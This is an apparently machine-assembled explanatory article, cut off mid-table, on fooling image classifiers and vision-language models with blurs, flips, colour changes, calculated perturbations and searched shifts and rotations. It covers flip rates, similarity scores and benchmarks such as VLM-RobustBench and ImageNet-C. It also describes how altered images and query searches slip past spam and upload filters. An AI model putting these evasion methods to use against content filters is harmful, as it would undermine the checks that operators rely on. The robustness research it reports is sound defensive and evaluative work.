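# Fooling image classifiers with simple alterations: how reliably it works and how much of the image survives

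## What counts as fooling an image classifier, and when is an altered image still useful?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "spam". A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its labels agree with those people gave a large set of example pictures. Classifiers sort photo libraries, screen uploads to websites and help cars read road signs. They also make mistakes that people would not. Blurring a picture slightly, tilting it, swapping its colours or changing its pixels by amounts too small to see may change the label, even though the picture plainly shows the same thing.

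How much of the picture survives matters as much as how often the label changes, because anyone can defeat a classifier by painting every picture solid grey.

Spammers were among the first to exploit the difference between what software detects and what people see. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get junk email past a filter and leave the message readable. By 2005 or 2006 (accounts differ by a year), spammers had begun putting their text inside images, which text filters couldn't read. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added random noise to the images. Image spam later declined, though *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) leaves open whether better filters were the cause, since image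 spam also took more time to generate and more bandwidth to send. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that neural networks trained on photographs had the same general weakness. Barely visible changes caused a whole set of correctly labelled photographs to be relabelled "ostrich". The researchers had been trying to learn what such networks respond to and, according to Biggio and Roli, had expected that changing a label would require a visible change to the object or its background.

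### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel for red, green and blue. From these it computes a score for each of its possible labels and returns the label with the highest score. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define an attack as successful if, after some change to the picture, the highest score belongs to a label other than the true one. Many classifiers also rescale the scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. If a picture of a cat gets 0.48 for "cat", 0.45 for "fox" and the rest for other labels, an alteration that raises "fox" just above "cat" is enough, even if the classifier isn't confident in either label.

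Many working systems instead make a yes-or-no decision by comparing a score with a threshold. A filter might score each upload for violent content and block everything at 0.80 or above. An alteration that lowers one picture's score from 0.83 to 0.79 gets it through, while a larger drop from 0.99 to 0.85 leaves another picture blocked. The operator chooses the threshold by balancing missed cases against wrongly blocked ones, so the same alteration can succeed at one threshold and fail at another with the same classifier.

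Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, can also serve as classifiers. Researchers give the model a fixed list of options and record its choice. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how slight differences from ordinary photography and processing can accumulate from word to word until the final answer changes, which the paper calls an answer flip. Longer written answers leave more room for these differences to accumulate.

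### Kinds of alteration, and what the person making them knows

An alteration is any change made to an image before it reaches the classifier. A *perturbation* slightly changes pixel values across the picture, like the grain in a photo taken in dim light. *Masking* covers, removes or replaces part of the picture, as a thumb over the corner of the lens would. A *transformation* applies one rule to the whole picture, such as converting it to black and white.

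How someone chose the alteration matters at least as much. A *blind edit*, such as rotating every picture ten degrees, is chosen without consulting the classifier. A *searched edit* is the most damaging of many edits tried on the classifier, such as different rotations. A *calculated perturbation* is computed from the classifier's gradients, which measure how its scores respond to each pixel.

These methods need different levels of access to the classifier. With white-box access, a person can inspect everything inside it. Biggio and Roli recommend this kind of access for finding out how badly a classifier can fail. With black-box access, a person sees only the classifier's answers, though Biggio and Roli point out that black-box attackers still know what the system is for and that its inputs are pixels. Between these two cases, an attacker may train a stand-in classifier on similar pictures,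 calculate a perturbation against it, and hope the perturbation also fools the real one. A blind edit needs no access, so its failure to fool a classifier reveals the least about how that classifier would fare against a determined attacker.

### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of images answered as expected before the alteration whose answer changes after it:

flip rate = (images right before and wrong after) ÷ (images right before)

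Papers often call the share of images that fool the classifier the attack success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) count only images that the classifier got right at first, so its ordinary mistakes don't inflate the rate. *Almost for Free* (2026) counts every changed answer as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another. A stricter count, used for targeted attacks, accepts only a particular wrong label chosen beforehand.

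A fall in average accuracy is a different quantity, because an alteration can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Write A for accuracy before the alteration, F for the flip rate and H for the share of all images that go from wrong to right. Then

fall in accuracy = A × F − H

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured answer changes in both directions for nine vision-language models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, inverting the colours turned 12.1% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, a net fall in accuracy of 10.4 points. The models had originally answered about 88% of the questions correctly, so the flip rate, the share of those correct answers that became wrong, was roughly 14%.

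The gap between the change in average accuracy and the share of answers spoiled can be far wider. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set on which the same models scored about 36%, a filter that evens out the spread of brightness turned 2.7% of answers from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right. Average accuracy moved by a tenth of a point, so an operator who looked only at the average could have thought the models were almost unaffected, though they had lost about one in thirteen of their correct answers. Some of these changes probably reflect lucky guesses on ten-option questions.

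Flip rates are also hard to compare when their denominators differ. For one model and one heavy resampling edit, Saxena and colleagues report a flip rate of 36.3% in one place and 32.4% in another, probably because one figure divides by the questions first answered correctly and the other by all questions. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that success rate and robust accuracy (the share of images still labelled correctly under the strongest alteration found within a stated limit) add up to 1 only if the classifier was perfect at the start. If a classifier starts at 80% accuracy, a flip rate of 50% leaves a robust accuracy of 40%.

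Unlike these figures, a collection of failures does not show how often an alteration works. In the same MMBench tests, a mild version of "glass blur", which jumbles neighbouring pixels as textured glass would, spoiled between 7.9% and 14.2% of all answers, depending on the model. That would provide many examples of failure, even though more than four in five answers were not spoiled. An alteration that works reliably has to fool the classifier on nearly every image it would otherwise get right. Szegedy and colleagues met that standard with calculated perturbations. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a slightly altered version that the network got wrong.

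Szegedy and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single patterns that mislead a classifier with high probability when added unchanged to natural photographs. But an alteration that fools one classifier may not fool another. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a small neural network misclassified only 2% of the perturbed images that had fooled a simple classifier every time.

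### When an altered image is still useful

The most basic test is whether people can still name what the picture shows. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if people give the altered picture the same label as the original, while the classifier labels the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly. People must also rate the altered picture as no more modified-looking than ordinary ones, within a small tolerance, which is a much harder condition to meet. The researchers tested six published attacks with 346 participants, three that change colours and three that use image-generating models, and none passed. A picture can be obviously altered and still easy to name, as with a black-and-white print of a colour photograph.

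Software can also compare the original and altered images and compute a similarity score. Nearly every paper reports one because it doesn't require recruiting people.

The altered image must also still serve its purpose, which depends on who is using it. A spam picture works as long as the recipient can read the offer. A photograph of a rash with shifted colours still shows a rash but may be useless to a dermatologist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of permitted changes for security reasons should describe at least one realistic scenario in which those rules would apply. Much of the literature limits pixel changes without offering such a scenario. These limits are convenient for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to what someone using a real picture for a real purpose would accept.

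### Similarity scores, with numbers

The simplest score in common use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Take the difference between the two pictures at each pixel value, square it, and average over the picture to get the mean squared error, MSE. Then

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

in decibels (dB), where higher means more alike. If every pixel value moves by 4 steps, the MSE is 16 and the PSNR is about 36 dB. Random noise with a standard deviation of 25.5 steps, a tenth of the scale, gives an MSE of about 650 and a PSNR of 20 dB. Doubling the size of a change always costs about 6 dB.

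The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for photographs averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255, or about 44 dB. Decibels alone do not predict how much accuracy a classifier loses. In their digit experiments, calculated perturbations at about 24 dB reduced accuracy to zero. The classifier still labeled 51% of digits correctly under random noise at about 0 dB, which left them hardly readable.

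Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small patches instead of single pixels. For matching patches in the two pictures, let m and n be the average brightness, s and t the standard deviations, and c the covariance, which is positive when the patches brighten and darken in the same places. As set out in *Understanding SSIM* (2020), the score is a product of three terms:

brightness = (2mn + C₁) ÷ (m² + n² + C₁)

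contrast = (2st + C₂) ÷ (s² + t² + C₂)

pattern = (c + C₂/2) ÷ (st + C₂/2)

The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 for ordinary images, prevent division by zero. Software computes the product around every pixel and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1, and the lowest possible score is close to −1.

Changes of the same size can have the same PSNR but different SSIM scores. Brightening every pixel by 4 steps gives a PSNR of 36 dB and affects only SSIM's brightness term, so a patch with average brightness 100 scores 0.999. Randomly adding 4 to some pixels and subtracting 4 from the rest gives the same PSNR, but SSIM drops to about 0.81 in a smooth patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2. In a patch of gravel with a standard deviation of 40, it stays above 0.99. This fits common experience, since speckle is visible on a clear sky but not on gravel.

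Researchers usually limit a perturbation with a budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, gives measured scores at three budgets. The PSNR column below is calculated by assuming that every pixel changes by the full budget. LPIPS is a learned score, and a lower value means the images are more alike.

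| Budget (ε) | PSNR, full budget used | SSIM in *RAID* | LPIPS in *RAID* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 30 dB | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 24 dB | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 18 dB | 0.47 | 0.40 |

*RAID* does not call even the smallest of these perturbations imperceptible, because a good score shows only that the measured distortion is low.

### Where the scores mislead

Viewers won't mind if a photograph is shifted three pixels to the left, but the shift lowers its similarity scores. In a picture 224 pixels wide made of vertical bars in two greys 100 steps apart, with ten edges between them, the shift makes three columns at each edge wrong by 100 steps. The PSNR is then about 17 dB, worse than the 20 dB for random noise with a standard deviation of 25.5 steps. SSIM has the same weakness. *Understanding SSIM* compares a one-pixel black-and-white checkerboard with its inverse, which is the same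 board shifted by one pixel. SSIM's pattern term falls to −0.9964, close to its minimum, although people can hardly tell the two boards apart at normal viewing distance. A variant called CW-SSIM tolerates small shifts and rotations better.

Colour inversion has a similar but larger effect. It swaps light and dark areas, as in a photographic negative, so the covariance between each original patch and its inverted copy is negative. *DSSIM* (2022) notes that SSIM can fall below zero only when this covariance is negative. For a patch with average brightness 100 and standard deviation 40, inversion leaves contrast unchanged, lowers the brightness term to 0.91 and lowers the pattern term to −0.96, giving an SSIM of about −0.88. Yet inversion fully preserves the *global structure*, meaning the arrangement of large parts and outlines as opposed to local texture and colour.

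High scores can be wrong as well. SSIM software commonly converts pictures to grey first, and *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99. Near black, scores can be too low. By the brightness formula, pure black compared with a black two steps lighter scores only 0.62, though the eye can barely tell them apart. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a method for protecting photos against misuse in AI-generated video, has an SSIM of 0.80, while its rivals score 0.82 to 0.86. Its developers attribute this to altering colour in ways that people notice less but that affect the scores more. They have an interest in that explanation, but the formulas show that it is possible.

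A good SSIM also adds little independent support to a good PSNR. *Understanding SSIM* collects earlier results showing that SSIM, computed without its constants, very closely follows the squared error in the same patches.

Learned measures are designed to do better by comparing the pictures with a neural network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known, LPIPS. It passes both pictures through a network, usually one trained to classify images, and records the internal responses at several layers. It then rescales and weights the responses, squares the differences between the two pictures' responses, averages them over the picture and adds up the layers. The weights come from the judgments of people who saw a small patch and two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the original.

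People agreed with one another on these choices 73.9% of the time. Squared pixel error and SSIM each matched people's choices about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing network responses gave 67% to 69% without any fitting to human choices, which closes between a third and a little over half of the gap between the first two measures and human agreement. One reason those two measures do worse is that blur changes pixel values modestly but appearance a great deal.

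A low LPIPS score does not establish that anyone can name the object, because the people in that study judged patches 64 pixels square, a size chosen partly to keep the picture's meaning from affecting their judgements. LPIPS is also built from a neural network, so it has the weaknesses of neural networks. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns that attackers can optimise against LPIPS itself and that different scores can give conflicting results for the same image, so it reports nine scores. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), some researchers still ask people to judge images because of the mismatch between scores and human perception.

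### Two ways to measure both things at once

How often an attack flips the classifier's label and how much it changes the image are only meaningful when reported together. *AttackBench* (2024) describes the two standard test designs for doing this. In a fixed-budget test, the experimenter sets the largest permitted change, finds the alteration within that limit that most disrupts the classifier, and counts how many images flip. In a minimum-change test, the experimenter looks for the smallest change that flips each image and records its size.

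Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures correctly, and the smallest changes that flip them are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 steps. A fixed-budget test at 4 steps (4/255) would give a flip rate of 70% and a robust accuracy of 30%. A minimum-change test would give a median of 3 steps. Both tests summarise the same curve, which shows the share of pictures still labelled correctly at each budget. Scionis and colleagues argue for publishing the whole curve because rankings based on a single budget are unstable. When they varied the budget on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all ten of the defended classifiers they compared moved by at least two places. Results also depend on how the size of a change is measured, since a classifier that withstands small changes across the whole picture may be fooled by large changes to a few pixels.

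The smallest change that fools a classifier shows how sensitive the classifier is. For judging security, Biggio and Roli prefer to fix a limit on the change and look for the strongest attack within it. They call it a misconception that an attack should be as small as possible, because somebody who wants to get a picture past a filter has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works and will alter the picture as much as the purpose allows.

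Both designs can overestimate the classifier's robustness in the same way. Finding that an alteration of 5 steps changes the classifier's label shows that 5 steps are enough, but a better search might have found that 3 are. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a high measurement can mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack was weak.

Making an ordinary edit stronger does not always make it more harmful. A pixel budget of 8 steps permits every change that a budget of 4 does, so the worst case cannot become less harmful as the budget grows, but a strong blur does not include a weak one. In Saxena and colleagues' tests on MMBench, about 30% of the edits did not do steadily more harm as their strength increased. Glass blur reduced one family of models' accuracy by 9.8 points at its mildest setting and 7.1 at its strongest, so testing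 only the strongest setting can miss the most damaging one.

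## How often does one ordinary edit change the answer?

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a common starting point for research on blind edits. The dataset contains ImageNet photographs altered by fifteen types of edit at five strengths each, 75 versions in all. The edits cover noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression.

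A classifier's score on one type of edit is the sum of its error rates at the five strengths, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of these scores over all the types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. An mCE of 50% means the classifier made about half as many errors as AlexNet.

A good mCE may only mean that a classifier is accurate in general. Saxena and colleagues later applied the measure to vision-language models, using Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the baseline, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 62.9%. But Qwen's error rate on unedited pictures was already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% compared with 14.7%). Hendrycks and Dietterich guarded against this with a relative score, which counts only the errors that an edit adds. They found negligible improvement on that score between AlexNet and ResNet, a much more accurate design from 2015. The newer networks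 did better on edited pictures mainly because they were more accurate overall.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found ways to improve robustness. One was a defence designed to stop calculated perturbations. Attackers had already found ways around it, but it still helped against ordinary changes. Progress has continued since. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its general-purpose vision network, with a simple classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models it compared.

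ImageNet-C may also make classifiers look more fragile than they would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes later researchers who object that the benchmark gives a classifier no prior information about an edit, even when the same edit recurs many times. A scratched camera lens, for example, spoils every picture in much the same way, and a classifier could adapt to that.

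### One edit at a time on ImageNet

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) tested single edits on all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two of the classifiers lost. Without edits, ResNet-50 labelled 76.1% of the pictures correctly and ViT-B/16 labelled 76.6%. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small square patches before analysing it.

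| Edit | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror left to right | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rotate 10 degrees | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Noise, standard deviation up to 25.5 steps | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Noise, standard deviation up to 51 steps | 23.2 | 13.6 |
| Zoom out to half height and width | 16.6 | 17.7 |
| Flip top to bottom | 24.6 | 29.6 |

These figures are drops in accuracy, which give only a lower limit on the flip rate. An edit that lowers accuracy by 24.6 points from 76.1% must have made at least 32% of the correct answers wrong (24.6 ÷ 76.1). For mirroring, the lower limit is only 0.3%, but the true flip rate could be much higher if mirroring corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

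The difference between the two flips probably comes from training. Developers commonly train ImageNet classifiers on randomly mirrored pictures but seldom on upside-down ones, which are also rare among photographs. Trying many shifts and rotations on each picture and keeping the one that hurts the classifier most is a harsher test than applying one rotation to every picture.

### Forty-nine edits on vision-language models

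VLM-RobustBench, published by Saxena and colleagues in March 2026, tested a much wider range of edits on 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Of the 49 edit types, 42 came in mild, medium and strong versions and seven had only one, which makes 133 settings. Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The main results are averages over the nine models that answered directly with a letter, and exclude the two that wrote out their reasoning first.

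Depending on the model, about 65% to 90% of mild edits lowered the MMBench score by at most one percentage point. Averaged over the 42 edits and nine models, a mild edit turned 1.8% of all answers from right to wrong, a medium one 3.4% and a strong one 6.3%. These correspond to flip rates of roughly 2%, 4% and 7%.

A few edits did far more damage. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average. For every model, the worst edit on MMBench was the strong version of "upsample", which enlarges the picture by a factor of six. It lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Molmo2-8B fell furthest, from 88.4% to 54.5%, so it lost at least 38% of its correct answers. Even the most damaging of the 133 settings left most of the correct answers intact.

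The next table gives the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the seven on-or-off edits and to mild glass blur. A negative number is a gain.

| Edit | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch contrast to the full range | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Remove colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swap the colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Even out the spread of brightness | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mirror left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
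| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Invert colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Flip top to bottom | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Flipping pictures top to bottom hurt performance on MMBench more than 39 of the 42 strong edits did. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on things being the usual way up. Maheshwari's results support this interpretation, since the ImageNet classifiers lost 25 to 30 points on upside-down images even though flipping an image doesn't change its correct label.

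The results for mirroring and colour inversion are harder to interpret because these models were answering questions, not only naming objects. The benchmark kept each question and its official answer when it altered the picture. But mirroring swaps left and right and reverses any lettering, and inversion turns a red car cyan. A model that calls the inverted car cyan is marked wrong, even though it has described the altered picture accurately. Saxena and colleagues don't separate such cases from real failures. These cases probably explain part of why mirroring lowered scores by 6.9 points on MMBench but by 0.2 points or less for the two ImageNet classifiers.

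### How much of the picture's value an edit destroys

An accuracy drop also depends on how many questions a model can answer without seeing the picture. With the pictures removed, the nine models got about 41% of MMBench and 24% of MMMU-Pro right, by guessing or from clues in the text. An edit that made the pictures useless would therefore lower their accuracy by about 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro.

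Saxena and colleagues correct for this with the relative corruption error, or RCE:

RCE = accuracy lost to the edit ÷ (accuracy with the picture − accuracy without it) × 100%

An RCE of 0% means the edit does no harm, and 100% means the model does no better than it would without the picture. For the top-to-bottom flip on MMBench, the average loss was 10.3 points and the picture added 46.7, so the RCE is 10.3 ÷ 46.7, or 22%. On MMMU-Pro the loss was only 4.2 points, but the picture added only 11.9, so the flip removed a larger share of the picture's contribution, about 35%. Strong upsampling removed 66% of that contribution on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro.

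The measure becomes unreliable when the picture contributes little. On MMMU-Pro, pictures raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by only 7.1 points, and two edits lowered it by 7.4, for an RCE of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call these edits "truly adversarial", but the excess over 100% comes from 0.3 points, or one or two questions in 532. Averaged over all 133 settings, the same model's RCE on MMMU-Pro was −6.8%, which would mean that editing the pictures improved its score.

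The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering lost more accuracy to its most damaging edit than the version that answers directly. The reasoning version scored 50.0% on unedited MMMU-Pro questions and lost 23.1 points, while the direct version scored 35.2% and lost 9.0. The reasoning version probably lost more because it made more use of the pictures.

### Why visible severity is a poor guide

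Cutting a picture's brightness to a tenth leaves it nearly black, but this lowered the models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points on average, a fifth of the drop from mild glass blur. Elsewhere the paper gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models, still well below their 7.0-point drop from that blur. Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these models take in a picture. Most use a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. Darkening lowers all the pixel values in a patch together, so its edges and textures keep their shape. Glass blur moves neighbouring pixels around, and resampling replaces pixels with blends of their neighbours. After either of these two edits, the patches may no longer resemble those the network learned from,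 even if a person hardly notices the difference.

How often one edit changes the answer depends on the edit. Strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion, which warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber, each turned between 26% and 36% of MMBench answers from right to wrong, depending on the model. Strong darkening did this to between 2.5% and 6.6% of answers, and strong JPEG compression to between 0.8% and 4.3%. The MMBench score fell by more than 10 points in 58 combinations of model and setting, and 38 of these involved resampling or geometric edits.

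Colour edits can also do harm, even when they leave every pixel where it was. Colour inversion lowered scores by 10 points. Solarising, which inverts only the brighter parts of a picture, lowered them by 5.6 points on average in its mild version and by 8.5 to 12.9 points in its strong one, depending on the model family. Strong shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light, lowered the scores of the Gemma and InternVL models by more than 12 points. The harm may depend on whether an edit preserves the local pattern of light and dark, which fits the results better than a simple division between spatial and colour edits. Darkening preserves that pattern, while inversion reverses it, solarising reverses part of it and noise disrupts it. This explanation is an inference from the results, and the benchmark did not test it directly.

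The part of the explanation about patches is weaker still, because Saxena and colleagues did not compare their models with any that work without patches. Maheshwari tested both kinds. ResNet-50, which does not divide pictures into patches, lost almost as much as ViT-B/16 when the picture shrank to half its height and width, and considerably more to noise. Maheshwari did not test glass blur or elastic distortion, so patches may still matter for those.

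It is also unclear what the two most striking edits, upsampling and glass blur, did to the images. For upsampling, the benchmark's written description gives only the enlargement factors, 1.5, 3 and 6. Enlarging a picture smoothly should hardly change what it shows. But if the software then cropped the result to its original size, a sixfold enlargement would leave only one thirty-sixth of the scene, and the models would have failed because most of the picture was missing. For glass blur, the only listed setting that increases with strength is the amount of smoothing. If the pixels moved equally far at every strength, the "strong" version would have smoothed away some of the scrambling that the "mild" version left visible. This could explain why glass blur did less harm as its nominal strength increased.

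The labels "mild" and "strong" come from software settings chosen separately for each edit, and nobody asked people how damaged the pictures looked. A comparison between mild glass blur and strong darkening therefore depends partly on how the settings were labeled, although a nearly black picture would look badly damaged to anyone.

Within a single edit type, severity predicts harm better than the paper's summary implies. On MMBench, the average rank correlation between strength and accuracy lost was 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up in strength did more harm. Of the 378 combinations of model and edit at each strength, two lost more than 10 points at the mild setting, nine at the medium and 38 at the strong. About 30% of edits did not do steadily more harm as strength increased, though a difference of a single question is enough to put an edit in that group. If strength had no effect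 on harm, the share would be about 83%, because five of the six possible orders of three different results break the expected one.

On MMMU-Pro the correlation was 0.34, and the effects of 56% of the edits did not follow the order of strength. Most edits barely changed accuracy there, so chance had more influence on which strength lowered it most. Visible severity is least useful for comparing different types of edit, such as a blur and a colour change.

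### Compressed models and scientific images

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models small enough to run on phones and other devices fail differently from larger ones. Erol compared SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed by storing each parameter in 4 bits. Erol applied a moderate Gaussian blur, the ordinary smooth kind, to 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly. Each model then got three wrong. Because both had started with every answer right, the 3-point drop in accuracy is also a flip rate of 3%, with a margin of error from 0% to 7%.

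This agrees with VLM-RobustBench, where Gaussian blur was not among the five most damaging edits on MMBench for any model at any strength. Smooth blur visibly softens a picture but leaves its parts in place.

The compressed and uncompressed versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B did equally well on the blurred pictures, each getting 97 of 100 right. Before the blur, the uncompressed version also got 97 right, while the compressed version got all 100. It started with a perfect score only because Erol had chosen pictures it got right. Erol also concludes that compression made the model more sensitive to blur, but these results are weak evidence for that.

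Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested seven models on chemistry and mathematics questions with pictures. They edited the pictures with blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping, each at four strengths. Three of the models were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developers' services. The table shows accuracy on the unedited pictures and average accuracy on the edited ones for two of the question sets. Rehman and Shafique give no MathVista result for Claude Opus 4.7.

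| Model | School chemistry (ScienceQA) | Mathematics (MathVista) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 85.1% → 80.3% | 60.2% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 58.0% → 53.5% | 32.0% → 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 58.5% → 43.6% | not given |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 87.2% → 84.2% | 69.6% → 68.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (open) | 85.1% → 84.0% | 71.9% → 69.4% |

Most of these losses are below 5 points, in line with the small average effects in VLM-RobustBench, and GPT-4.1 was no more robust than the two open models. Claude Opus 4.7's 15-point loss is the exception, but there is reason to doubt it. When Rehman and Shafique cropped more and more of the same chemistry pictures from one side, the model averaged 68.7%, ten points higher than with the pictures intact.

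On a third set, of chemistry questions in the style of an Indian entrance exam, Claude Opus 4.7 answered none correctly when the pictures were intact and 13.6% correctly when parts were cut away. Rehman and Shafique argue that a software error did not cause this, because repeated runs gave the same result. But every run used the same prompts and the same method of reading the answers, so a fault in either would have recurred.

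That third set is too hard and apparently too small to measure robustness. No model scored above 22% on the intact pictures, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 46 questions. Five of the seven models did slightly better on average after the edits. Rehman and Shafique interpret the low scores on edited pictures as high sensitivity to visual damage, although the scores were about as low before the edits. Their combined fragility index rates InternVL2.5-8B four times as fragile on this set as on school chemistry, even though its accuracy on this set rose from 21.7% to 23.2% after the edits.

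Neither benchmark tested closed models on the edits that did the most damage in VLM-RobustBench. Saxena and colleagues used only open models, and BRUCE does not include glass blur, upsampling, elastic distortion, flips or colour inversion.

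## How much does it help to search among small shifts and rotations?

A blind edit gets one try at each picture, while a searched edit gets several. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance that none of the ten tries changes the classifier's label is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the flip rate rises from 10% to 65%.

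Real searches usually fall short of this because different edits tend to fool the classifier on the same pictures. Suppose half the pictures never flip and the other half flip on one try in five. The average chance per try is still 10%, but ten tries flip only 45% of the pictures. In the extreme case, a tenth of the pictures flip under every edit and the rest under none, so ten tries flip no more pictures than one try does.

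### Ten random tries and 775 systematic ones

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much searching helps on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's size in each direction (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). They filled any empty space with black. People notice a 30-degree tilt at once, but it seldom stops them from naming the object.

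The researchers compared four ways of choosing a shift and rotation: one random combination, the worst of ten random combinations, a full grid of 775 combinations (5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles), and a gradient search. The gradient search starts from a random combination and adjusts it in 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers with standard training.

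| Dataset | Unaltered | One random try | Worst of 10 | Full grid | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 26.0 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 31.4 | 63.1 |

On ImageNet, these accuracies imply flip rates of at least 17% for one try, 37% for ten and 59% for the full grid. If the ten tries had been independent, at 17% each, they would have flipped about 84% of pictures. Going from one try to ten added 20 percentage points, and the next 765 tries added only 22. Engstrom and colleagues also found that, for most pictures, only a few grid combinations fooled the classifier, but for a substantial minority, at least a fifth of the combinations did.

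Searching therefore made the attack almost completely reliable on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where the classifier stayed correct under every combination for about four in ten of the images it had originally classified correctly. Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 45.0% with 31 angles and no shifts, compared with 60.4% with 25 shifts and no rotation.

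The gradient search worked poorly. On ImageNet, its 200 steps did about as much damage as a single random try, and on CIFAR-10 slightly less. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the classifier's error as they moved and turned a picture, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that only climbs gets stuck on the nearest peak. The angles that fooled a classifier were also scattered. It might fail at 8 degrees, succeed at 12 and fail again at 20. The search could adjust only three numbers here, and gradients work far better when it can adjust every pixel.

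The most effective method needs only the classifier's outputs, so black-box access limits an attacker less than usual. Each try takes one query, and searching the full grid takes 775 per picture.

On ImageNet, defending the classifier by training it on randomly shifted and rotated pictures raised accuracy under the full grid by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten. Training on the worst of ten transformations worked much better, raising accuracy under the grid from 31.4% to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adding a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each picture raised accuracy under the grid to 56%.

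### Why moving a picture by one pixel matters

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the picture. If the picture moves, the filters' responses should move with it, and their total over the whole picture should stay the same. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain why the total changes anyway. To save computation, many networks repeatedly throw away part of their data, for example by keeping only every second value. The remaining values can then misrepresent the original pattern, which is called *aliasing*.

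The table below shows how a filter responds to one small feature, such as an eye, somewhere in a row of seven positions. The two middle columns show the same feature one pixel apart. "Keep every second value" means keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh.

| Step | Feature in fourth place | Feature in third place | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
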